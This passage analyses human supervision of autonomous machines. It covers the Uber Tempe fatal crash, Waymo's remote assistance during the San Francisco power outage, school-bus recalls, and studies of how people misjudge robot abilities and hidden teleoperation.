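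| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Changes its classification repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Still looking down |
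| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back from braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control when the operator steers | Starts to steer left |

The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour just before it hit her. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The car's sensors detected the woman in plenty of time, but the software failed to predict where she was going. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it couldn't tell that she was moving steadily across the road. The software also couldn't assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who wasn't near a crosswalk. Yet Uber trained its operators to expect such crossings, and operators told investigators that they encountered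 them routinely.

*Braking and alerts.* Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so it programmed the car to wait one second after detecting an emergency. During that second, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the car didn't alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision, not just to make the impact less severe.

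The car, a Volvo, had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's installation switched these off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in a British test on a closed track, the standard car also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly.

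According to records, the operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. The longest of these glances lasted 26.5 seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had recorded no such activity. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

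The operator's television show was already playing when the trip began, so Bainbridge's half-hour limit can't explain why she was watching it. Her longer experience with the car may explain more, since she had completed the same route in autonomous mode 73 times. The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of *automation complacency*, in which people monitor a system less carefully than they should, often because it rarely fails. She had also broken a clear company rule against using phones, which is compatible with complacency because people may be more willing to break such a rule when their attention seems unnecessary.

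*Company oversight.* Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. It then gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. This removed someone who might have noticed the danger or told the operator to put her phone away. Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings, even though it had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. Uber also had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

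The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency. The NTSB also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross there, probably while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

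Explaining the crash requires looking at both the car and its operator. The car made classification errors and delayed braking, but Uber expected a prototype to make mistakes and relied on the operator to prevent them from causing a crash. The explanation therefore has to include the weakness of that safeguard. Looking only at the operator would explain why nobody took over in time, but not why the car gave her almost no warning, why its emergency braking was off or why she was alone. It would also put the blame on the person least able to change any of these things.

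A better alert alone might not have enabled an operator who was looking away to prevent the crash. About 19 minutes earlier, the system had warned the same operator that it was about to stop driving, and she took control 3 seconds later. She might have responded faster in an emergency, but if she again needed 3 seconds, an alert 1.2 seconds before impact, when the software first predicted the collision, would have come too late. So would Volvo's own warning, which came 2.5 seconds before impact in the simulation. An operator who was already watching the road could have prevented the crash, and automatic braking probably could have too.

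### When do people catch failures?

Accidents make supervision look worse than it is, because when a supervisor stops a robot in time, there is usually no crash for the NTSB to investigate. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash. A fair assessment of their operators would have to count the dangerous situations they handled as well as the one they missed.

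People can also know things that a machine doesn't. In an experiment with a simulated air-defence system, participants had to identify approaching aircraft as friendly or hostile. When they had little to do and had information that the computer lacked, every arrangement that involved a person did better than the computer alone. A hospital technician may know that a ward has moved to another floor when the robot's map still shows its old location.

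The time a person has to respond is even more important. Bainbridge thought an operator could safely shut down a process by hand if it could run for several minutes while they worked out what was wrong. Most failures of a hospital delivery robot allow this much time once the robot has stopped somewhere safe. For somewhat faster failures, people can gain time with responses they have practised until they are automatic, such as pressing the brake.

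Supervisors are also more likely to catch a failure they can see, but automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. For example, if one of a robot's wheels starts to drag, its software may steer slightly the other way to keep it straight. The technician sees nothing unusual until the wheel jams and the robot blocks a corridor. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously and monitor themselves for unusual changes. The robot could report that it had been correcting its steering more than usual for an hour.

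In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021) tested a system with several features that should help a remote supervisor. Twenty people guided a simulated robot through a disaster area to find a victim. They could steer it with a joypad or let it drive itself to a point they chose on a map. For half of them, the software could also switch between the two modes. Every switch set off an alarm, a spoken message and a notice on the screen. The experimenters made the robot's laser sensor unreliable for 30 seconds in each trial, but participants could see the false readings on their screens. At another time, participants had to compare pictures of rotated objects, which distracted them from driving.

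Before the trials, participants trained for 20 to 25 minutes and had to complete an obstacle course without a collision. Over five trials, they reported more trust in the robot and a better understanding of it, especially when the software could also switch modes. This suggests that people can learn to share control with a remote robot if each transfer of control is clear and they have practised it. But their ratings don't measure how many failures they would catch, and every short trial included a fault, which is very different from supervising a robot that fails once a month.

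Supervisors who rarely take over need deliberate practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift, or train on a simulator. A hospital could ask its technician to steer one robot back to its charger every day. Some operators may welcome this. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching the process to manual. Practice can't cover faults that nobody has thought of, so for extreme situations she recommended teaching general strategies rather than specific responses. She added that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little experience in everyday work.

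Limits on workload help too, but solutions to one problem can create another. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's idea of irony to the field's own usual remedies of training, procedures, design and automation. Uber's tablet, for example, made recording events easier, which was one of the company's reasons for removing the second person. But the remaining operator then had to look away from the road to use it.

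When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. If the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds, a new camera system immediately sent an alert to the car and a report to a supervisor. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to 4 hours per shift, which is still much longer than the half-hour in the vigilance experiments, although a city street gives a person more to look at than a display that barely changes.

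Uber also made the car less dependent on its operators. It removed the one-second delay, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and reduced the maximum test speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour. In the company's own simulation of the Tempe crash, a later version of its software started braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman without human help. Bainbridge had called for a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within a few seconds, whatever it cost. She thought that if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the system.

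## What do robotaxi services show about the people behind an autonomous machine?

A robotaxi carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat to do the job Uber gave its operator in Tempe. People still respond remotely when the car's software requests help, talk to passengers, and retrieve the car when it gets stranded. The best-documented case is Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet and is the leading robotaxi provider in the United States. Its cars seem to need little human help on an ordinary day, but one evening in San Francisco they needed far more than the company could provide.

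### How Waymo's remote assistance works

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that run autonomous vehicles about their remote staff. Waymo described its own arrangements in a letter to him dated 17 February 2026. They work roughly like this:

1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a question. It may ask even when it could confidently go on. No agent has been watching it.
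2. Software passes the question to a free agent who has a certificate for that kind of request.
3. While it waits, the car stays in control and keeps working on the problem. It resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent replies.
4. If the question is still open, the agent answers it. The task may be as simple as checking whether the car is empty or clean, or as complex as suggesting a path around an obstacle.
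5. The car's software uses the advice, delays acting on it or refuses it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car put off taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.
6. The agent goes back to a common pool and takes the next request from any car.

Agents usually answer within seconds. They provide remote assistance, not remote operation. Waymo doesn't rely on them to prevent collisions, and if the connection fails, the car should find a safe place to pull over. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme and confirmed that it followed industry best practice for remote assistance.

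The rules are stricter for moving a car that has stopped on a fast road. Only the Event Response Team, a group of senior agents based in the United States, may prompt it to move from the lane beside the shoulder onto the shoulder. The car then travels a short distance at 2 miles per hour with its wheels at a fixed angle. In February 2026 Waymo said that nobody had used this tool outside training. On other roads, when advice isn't enough to get a car moving, someone has to go to it and move it manually.

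Tesla, which has run driverless taxis in Austin since June 2025, gives its remote staff more control. According to its letter to Markey on 26 March, they can change the car's path, move it a short way forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it directly. They can take over only when the car is stationary or barely moving, and cannot drive it faster than 10 miles per hour. In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Tesla (2026) stressed that all its remote operators work in the United States and hold American driving licences. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine licences.

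Tesla can therefore move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it, but delays in the connection matter more. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Such delays make little difference to a person answering a question but could make a large difference to someone steering. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

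### How many cars does each agent support?

Waymo has about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. It gave the 70 and 3,000 figures in its letter and in *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026), and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) also reports them. Waymo keeps its ratio of agents to cars confidential. The figure of 43 is not a fan-out in the usual sense, because the agents don't supervise particular cars and some of the fleet is presumably parked or charging at any time.

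None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often people help their cars, which his office considers essential for judging how autonomous the cars are. Waymo replied that the raw number of requests is not material, because its cars resolve most of them alone, and that the details are trade secrets.

Waymo's published figures put an upper limit on how much remote help each trip receives. Seventy agents working around the clock have about 706,000 minutes a week between them, and the fleet provides more than 400,000 trips a week. Even with no idle time, that is less than 1.8 minutes of an agent's time per trip on average, so remote staff cannot be driving the cars for most of their journeys. But 1.8 minutes is enough for ten answers of ten seconds each, so the limit doesn't show how many trips would have failed without help. A regulator would also need to know how often a car could not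 continue until someone answered.

Averages also don't show how long cars wait when many need help at once. Suppose 300 cars send a question at the same moment and each answer takes a minute. The 70 agents would answer 280 cars in the first four minutes, so the last 20 would wait four minutes for an agent. If only half the agents had the right certificate, the last 20 would wait eight minutes.

Four minutes might be tolerable once, but in a power cut, a car that gets past one dark traffic light soon reaches another. Suppose 700 cars are in the affected area and each drives for 4 minutes before it needs another answer. The agents can give 70 answers a minute, so each car gets one only every 10 minutes and spends the other 6 standing still. It would help to have more agents, fewer cars on the road, or cars that needed help less often. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors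 how busy its remote staff are and will add staff or reduce the number of available cars if necessary.

### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025 a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Waymo (2026) described the events to the Public Utilities Commission. The city's emergency and transport departments gave their account two weeks later in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

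| Time | Event | Source of the account |
|---|---|---|
| 12 noon | Waymo's cars begin to meet dark traffic lights | Waymo |
| 2.20 p.m. | Firefighters arrive at the electricity substation that caused the outage and have to move a Waymo car out of the way | City |
| 3 p.m. | Waymo starts to bring some cars back because its own buildings have lost power | Waymo |
| 5 p.m. | Requests for help begin to far exceed the usual number, and answers slow down | Waymo |
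| 5.14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes | City |
| 5.43 p.m. | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car that is blocking a unit on its way to a fire, and are still on hold ten minutes later | City |
| 5.55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of problems with autonomous vehicles than at any other time that day | City |

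Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the company says they did so successfully in the vast majority of cases. Sometimes a car requests confirmation from a human agent that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. This is a sensible precaution for a single car, but when hundreds of cars requested confirmation on the same evening, the agents could not keep up, and some cars stood still at junctions.

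Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. No car had to malfunction for the streets to become blocked, but the cars were designed to send requests to staff, and Waymo failed to keep up with them. The management failure is therefore hard to separate from the cars' design, and Waymo's remedies address both. Staff now get an alert when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, and they can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests.

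Waymo recorded 1,593 stops in the affected area that met the commission's definition, which covers stops of two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo warned that the total may include ordinary delays in heavy traffic. More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, at most 63, someone retrieved the car by hand, though some of these cars were parked out of the way.

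The stops could do considerable harm even with a high rate of recovery. The 96 per cent would include a car that blocked a bus for 40 minutes before driving away. Seven of the 42 incidents the city recorded that day involved Waymo cars blocking public transport, and one delayed a vehicle by 41 minutes. The previous Saturday, the city had recorded six incidents involving autonomous vehicles of any kind.

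Waymo and the city also disagree about how many cars first responders had to move. Waymo knew of two, while the city had records of at least four. The city thinks its own count is probably too low, because its staff were busy with the emergency and had little time to write reports. It also admits that it cannot use its records to fully separate the problems caused by the cars from those caused by the power failure. The large majority of that day's emergency calls were unrelated to autonomous vehicles.

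Calls to Waymo's telephone line for first responders formed a second queue. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., emergency dispatchers called the line 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold, with one call lasting 53 minutes. In the end the mayor contacted Waymo directly. The company had already had some warning of this problem in June 2025, when dispatchers called the same line five times during another emergency without getting an effective response. Waymo acted then only after the mayor sent a text message.

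A shorter queue for the cars would not necessarily have helped the dispatchers. A firefighter who finds a Waymo robotaxi in the road may first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker. If Waymo cannot move the car remotely, it can release the controls so that the firefighter can move it. Each step takes a firefighter away from the emergency, and every step after the hand signals requires someone at Waymo to answer.

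At a hearing in March 2026, city supervisors watched video of the blocked streets. One of them, Bilal Mahmood, pointed out fire trucks and buses stuck behind "helpless Waymos" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo apologised for the disruption. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, the company agreed with officials that it relied too much on first responders to remove its disabled cars.

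Tesla told the commission that its own cars in San Francisco completed every ride that day without interruption. This is weak evidence about remote support, because those cars had human drivers supervising a driver-assistance system. It does show one advantage of having a driver, who can look at a dark junction and decide when to cross without waiting in a queue for remote support.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

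A remote agent can also give a prompt but wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. Texas law requires other drivers to stop for such a bus. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is the NTSB's preliminary account of the incident.

An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" and a fourth vehicle went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind followed. In all, six vehicles, including the Waymo car, passed the bus illegally. There was no crash.

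Markey's office thinks the case casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars will ignore dangerous advice. It also asks whether the agent had an American licence or was looking at outdated images. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. But the agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines cannot explain this mistake.

A car can reject a suggested path if its own sensors detect a cyclist there, but it is much less able to reject a person's answer to a question its software could not resolve. If the software could not tell whether the bus's signals were active, it had little basis for overruling a person who said they were not. The ability to reject advice works best when the advice conflicts with something the sensors clearly detect, so it offers the least protection in the ambiguous situations for which remote assistance exists.

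A car that waits unnecessarily at a school bus holds up traffic for a minute or so, but one that goes too soon may hit a child. Waymo could require two agents to agree before a car passes a bus, or have the car wait until the bus moves. A second agent would help less if both were looking at the same unclear picture.

### Software faults and the recalls

Waymo's cars had been passing school buses for months before this, and the company blamed its software for the earlier cases. It explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. The cars were designed to avoid getting in the way of certain vehicles, including buses. In September 2025 Waymo widely deployed software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The new software could classify a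 car that had stopped for a school bus as impeding the bus, and the car would then drive on to get out of its way.

The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and between 5 and 17 November the company updated the software in all 3,067 affected cars. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the fault. In December it formally declared a recall, although the cars already had the new software and none had to go to a workshop.

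Austin's school district had counted 19 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo cars by late November. It asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) noted this request and asked the company on NHTSA's behalf whether it would comply. Keeping the cars off the road would have protected children at those times from mistakes by either the software or a human agent.

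Waymo cars kept passing school buses illegally after the update. Besides the case in January, one passed a school bus in Austin on 25 March 2026, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). On 6 November NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has fixed the defect. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026) gives its number as RQ26006. The query covers 2,895 cars, and NHTSA says most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished the update. Waymo replied that its cars had improved significantly and had received no citations since March, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

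Not every incident after the update shows that the update failed. In the January case, the car stopped correctly and moved only after the agent answered. An update to the car's reasoning about impeding buses could not have corrected the agent. If the other later cases had the same cause, Waymo needs to improve its agents' training, their view of the scene or the way cars use their answers. If the cars moved off without asking anyone, the software is still at fault. Investigators can tell which happened only by examining each incident's record of requests and answers, which Waymo says it keeps.

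Other recalls seem to concern software alone. In June 2026 Waymo recalled cars because a fault allowed them to enter roads closed for construction, according to the Albanian news site Albeu (2026). The problem evidently persisted, because in November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways after its cars entered active construction zones. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide.

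On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, as Reuters reported in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times, 2026). One was for cars that might enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, and Waymo was still working on the remedy. The other concerned junctions where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished updating the cars for this fault on 6 November.

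### Fewer crashes and new burdens

Waymo's cars may still be safer than human drivers. In its letter to Markey, Waymo claimed that over its first 127 million fully autonomous miles, its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano also found far fewer injury crashes in a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. Peer reviewers can check a study's methods, but a comparison by researchers independent of Waymo would be stronger evidence.

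Modest errors in the comparison would probably not reverse a 90 per cent reduction, but the figure doesn't establish much about deaths. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year in roughly 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or about 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, one would expect only one or two deaths in 127 million miles, too few for a reliable comparison. The figure also describes past software on the roads where Waymo was then operating. The school-bus fault appeared with a single release, and a later release or a move onto new roads could introduce another fault.

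The cars still crash. In January 2026 one travelling at 17 miles per hour near a school in Santa Monica braked for a child but still hit her, causing minor injuries. A remote agent was not in a position to prevent the collision but, according to the NTSB, called the emergency services afterwards and later directed the car to the kerb.

Crash statistics leave out most of what happened in San Francisco. They don't count the delay when a robotaxi stops in front of an ambulance, even though the patient may suffer for it. They also omit the dispatcher's hour on hold and the firefighter's time spent moving a car. A fleet can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still create new work for people who never chose to use it.

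Suppose a fleet has 2 serious crashes a year where human drivers would have had 20. Ambulance crews attend 18 fewer crashes, spread over the year. If 60 of the cars then get stranded during one power cut, the crews face the extra work within a few hours, when the city needs them most. The city may still be better off overall, but passengers and other road users get most of the benefit, while much of the harm falls on emergency workers and the people waiting for them.

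The burden arises partly because a human driver can usually move a car at once when a firefighter shouts, and these 829 cars have no driver. Waymo replaced the drivers with a much smaller number of remote agents, which works well as long as few cars need help at the same time. Human drivers make many mistakes, but they seldom all make the same one at once, as cars with the same software and remote staff can. Sharing software also allowed Waymo to correct a fault in more than 3,000 cars within two weeks, which nobody could do with 3,000 drivers.

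San Francisco's departments worry mainly about larger fleets in larger emergencies, such as an earthquake that brings down the telephone network and blocks evacuation routes. They have asked the state to make robotaxi companies write emergency plans and rehearse them with the city. They also want to know how many cars stop, where and for how long. Waymo voluntarily released its total for the December outage but still treats its regular reports of such stops as confidential.

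## Do users know what a robot can do and who controls it?

Waymo trains the people who remotely assist its cars, but a patient who meets a delivery robot in a hospital corridor has had no training. To deal with it sensibly, she needs to know what it can do, what it is doing now, whether a person is watching through its cameras or operating it, and how to stop it. She may know one of these things without knowing the others. For example, a screen on the robot may show that it is waiting for a lift, but not that a technician in another city can see her. Experiments suggest that untrained people often misjudge robots' abilities and can hardly tell whether a person is in control.

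### Judging ability from appearance and one success

In *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*, Malle, Fischer and colleagues argue that robots often give social signals without having the abilities that those signals indicate in people. If a porter looks where a nurse is looking, he has probably understood which trolley she means. A robot can turn its head the same way using a simple algorithm, without understanding anything.

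According to research that Malle and colleagues cite, people expect a robot with a torso, arms and fingers to perceive, learn, act and communicate, and they expect one with skin, eyelashes and clothes to have feelings and a sense of right and wrong. Pepper, a humanoid robot from SoftBank, has arms that seem to gesture and a head that seems to follow people. Its marketing mentioned an "emotional engine", but Malle and colleagues report that it had no programmed model of emotion. The owner of a Roomba may overestimate it too, but she can correct her mistake by checking whether the floor is clean.

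People also infer one skill from another. Malle and colleagues point out that a robot might tutor a child well but fail to recognise that the child is choking on a toy. The inference would be safe with a human tutor, because almost everyone who can teach a child to read also knows what choking looks like, but a robot's developers may have taught it only to tutor. Training one model on many tasks may make such inferences somewhat safer, but π0.5 could switch on a stove and still fail when someone called the stove a hot plate.

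A single success is weak evidence that a robot can reliably repeat even the same task, especially if the robot's maker chose which attempt to show. If a robot succeeds 30 per cent of the time and its maker films ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent.

Nakajima (2026), in *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures*, measured how well people judge robots from videos. In the summer of 2025, 9,341 adults in six countries each watched 12 short videos. They said whether each robot could do its task only in a laboratory or also in real-world conditions, and which of three other tasks it could do. Without any added information, they were right about the conditions 46 per cent of the time and about the tasks 28 per cent, which is worse than random guessing. They overestimated the conditions the robot could handle in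 44 per cent of cases and the tasks it could do in 35 per cent. The remaining 37 per cent of answers about tasks were wrong in some other way, presumably mostly because people underestimated the robot. People therefore seem to both overestimate and underestimate robots. All the real footage came from the institute that employed Nakajima, so other makers' videos might give different results.

### Does fluent speech make a robot seem more capable?

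Malle and colleagues wrote before large language models were common in robots. A robot with such a model can explain how to unload a dishwasher whether or not it can lift a plate. People who can talk sensibly about housework can usually do it, so users will probably think a robot is more physically capable if it speaks fluently.

Direct evidence for this is scarce. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) compared robots that looked more or less human, but left the effect of ChatGPT-like conversation to later research. *Gaze-supported Large Language Model Framework for Bi-directional Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) compared robot speech produced by a language model with scripted speech. Ratings of perceived confidence averaged 5.6 with the language model and 4.4 with the script, but usability ratings did not differ significantly. Some participants also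 criticised the language model's long delays and inappropriate answers, so fluent speech can reveal a robot's limits as well as hide them.

Other studies show that impressions can spread from one quality to another. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), people who talked to a more competent chatbot found it more useful and trustworthy, and also felt closer and more similar to it. But a chatbot has no body, so the study couldn't test beliefs about physical abilities such as lifting plates. *Does the Appearance of Autonomous Conversational Robots Affect User Spoken Behaviors* (2025) found that conference visitors used more complex sentences with ERICA, a very human-like robot, than with the less human-like TELECO. The researchers suggest that visitors assumed ERICA could understand such sentences. If so, visitors judged the robot's language ability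 from its appearance, rather than its other abilities from its language.

Fluent speech plausibly makes people expect a robot to be better at using its hands, but this has not been established. A better test would use the same robot with two ways of speaking, one more fluent than the other, and ask people in each case whether it could carry a full saucepan.

A talking robot can also describe its own limits. In *What Can You Say to a Robot?*, Reimann, Hindriks and colleagues (2025) had 120 people order food from a humanoid robot waiter that used GPT-4. One version began by saying that it would seat them and take their order, that it might misunderstand them, and that it worked best if they kept to the expected conversation. People enjoyed talking to this version more than to one that only apologised for mistakes (3.9 out of 5, compared with 3.3), but their trust in its performance did not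 differ significantly. Reimann and colleagues did not test whether people could describe the robot's abilities more accurately. A general warning about misunderstandings would not have told them much about those abilities, and a specific statement such as "I can take your order, but I can't carry it" would tell a guest more.

### Showing people what a robot is doing

A robot can also display its decisions as it makes them. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, tested this with R5, a small tracked robot that searches for people. Its program has six priorities, such as "Sleep", "Protect Motors" and "Detect Human", and a screen highlighted whichever was active.

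In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of the robot, about half of them with the display. In the second, 55 adults at a science centre in Bristol watched the robot in person, with the display on at some times and off at others. Participants then explained in their own words what the robot was doing and why, and a researcher scored their answers for accuracy.

| Measure | Without display | With display |
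|---|---|---|
| Accuracy out of 6, video | 1.86 | 3.39 |
| Accuracy out of 6, robot seen directly | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's aim, video | 68% | 74% |
| Said they understood the robot's aim, robot seen directly | 50% | 89% |

The display nearly doubled the accuracy of people's explanations in both experiments. People can feel that they understand a robot when they can explain very little of what it does. Two-thirds of those who saw the plain video, without the display, said they understood the robot's aim, but their group scored less than 2 out of 6 on average.

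Even with the display, many participants badly misunderstood the robot. One person with a science or engineering degree wondered whether it was about to throw something into a bucket. In the video experiment, the display made people more likely to say that the robot was thinking (65 per cent, compared with 36 per cent without it), but not that it was more intelligent. The difference in how many people said it was thinking was not significant among those who saw the robot directly. The video result gives some support to Malle and colleagues' worry that a robot which explains itself may seem more sophisticated than it is.

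The words on the screen probably account for part of the improvement, since "Detect Human" tells people what the robot is looking for. Such labels are a reasonable way to inform people, but they require a program with a few priorities that a designer can name, and a vision-language-action model has no such list. The display also showed R5's current state, not its abilities. R5 detected people by body heat and could mistake an animal for a person, which nobody could have learned from the words "Detect Human".

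In Wortham and Rogers's *The Muttering Robot*, a robot spoke its decisions aloud, which improved people's understanding of it about as much as a display had. Speech could help someone who can't see a screen, such as a porter walking behind a delivery robot, though it would probably disturb patients trying to sleep.

### Hidden operators

In a *Wizard-of-Oz study*, a concealed person operates a robot that participants believe to be autonomous. This lets researchers study how people would react to an ability before anyone has built it. Malle and colleagues think the method rarely does harm, but they point out that researchers don't always explain the trick thoroughly afterwards. Some participants may leave believing that robots can already do what the hidden person did.

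Participants are unlikely to discover by themselves that a hidden person is operating a robot. In *AI or Human?*, Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell (2025) told 34 people that either a person or an AI would be operating a two-armed robot. Each participant asked the robot for information and handed it a package. A hidden person typed the robot's replies for half of the participants, and a language model produced them for the other half. Participants identified the operator correctly in 71 of 136 judgments (52 per cent).

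Participants answered "AI" about three-quarters of the time, whoever was in control, and so mistook the hidden person for an AI in 50 of 68 judgments. Hriscu and colleagues had made the task difficult by using the same synthetic voice for both operators and delaying the language model's replies to imitate typing. The robot's movement routines were also the same in both cases, so the experiment shows only that people couldn't recognise a human operator from what the robot said and when it replied.

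In *Can People Distinguish Human and AI Agency in Humanoid Teleoperation?* (Li, Dendo and colleagues, 2026), fifty people watched eight clips of a humanoid and rated its controller from −10 (AI) to 10 (human). The clips were 5 to 40 seconds long and included facial expressions and gestures. Average ratings for human and AI control differed by only 0.34 points. People might do better in a longer conversation, which this preliminary study did not test.

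People can also believe that someone is operating a robot when no one is. *Evaluation of Impression Difference of a Domestic Mobile Manipulator* (2025) cites an experiment in which users talking to a person through a robot still felt that person's presence when the dialogue was automatic. In Nakajima's experiment, viewers thought that a person was operating the robot in 65 per cent of the videos where this was true and in 55 per cent of those where it wasn't, so they were only slightly better than chance at telling the two apart.

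With each video, Nakajima also gave half the participants a text stating whether a person was operating the robot. This raised the share of correct answers about remote operation by only 2.9 percentage points, so many viewers probably ignored the text or did not believe it. It reduced overestimates of the conditions in which a robot could work by 1.6 points, but this effect was no longer detectable in later videos without a text. Nakajima blames undisclosed remote operation and computer-generated images for distorting the public's view of robots, but on these figures they account for only a small part of the error. Labels are still very easy to add, and viewers have no other reliable way to find out who is in control.

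A remotely operated demonstration shows what the robot's body can do, but the audience may think it is seeing what the software can do. A hidden operator can make a large difference, as the gap between human operators and learned policies in *RoboDojo* suggests. At a Tesla event in October 2024, Optimus humanoids poured drinks and chatted with guests. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, people remotely controlled part of this, and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, did not mention it on stage.

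### NEO and its remote experts

The American company 1X is much more open about the people who help operate NEO, a $20,000 home humanoid for which it began taking preorders in October 2025. If NEO doesn't know how to do a chore, its owner can schedule a session with a "1X Expert", an employee who wears a virtual-reality headset and controls the robot remotely.

Buyers could still misunderstand the company's publicity. The company promises on its website that "NEO works autonomously by default", as quoted by The NESS (2025). In the launch video, a 1X vice president told buyers to schedule their chores and "focus on what matters while Neo does the rest", according to The Express Tribune's *£15k humanoid robot cleaner Neo sparks privacy fears with ‘expert mode’ feature*. But when The Wall Street Journal spent a day testing NEO at the company's headquarters that month, the robot completed no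 tasks by itself, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. With a person controlling it, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and almost fell while closing a dishwasher.

The website's claim is technically consistent with the newspaper's test. "By default" describes NEO's self-directedness, since nobody steers it unless the owner arranges a session. A buyer could easily take it as a claim about self-sufficiency, meaning that NEO can do most chores without help. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, was clearer. The Jerusalem Post reported that he admitted remote operators would do most of the work at first. He has since said that NEO will handle most tasks autonomously later in 2026, though not very well to begin with.

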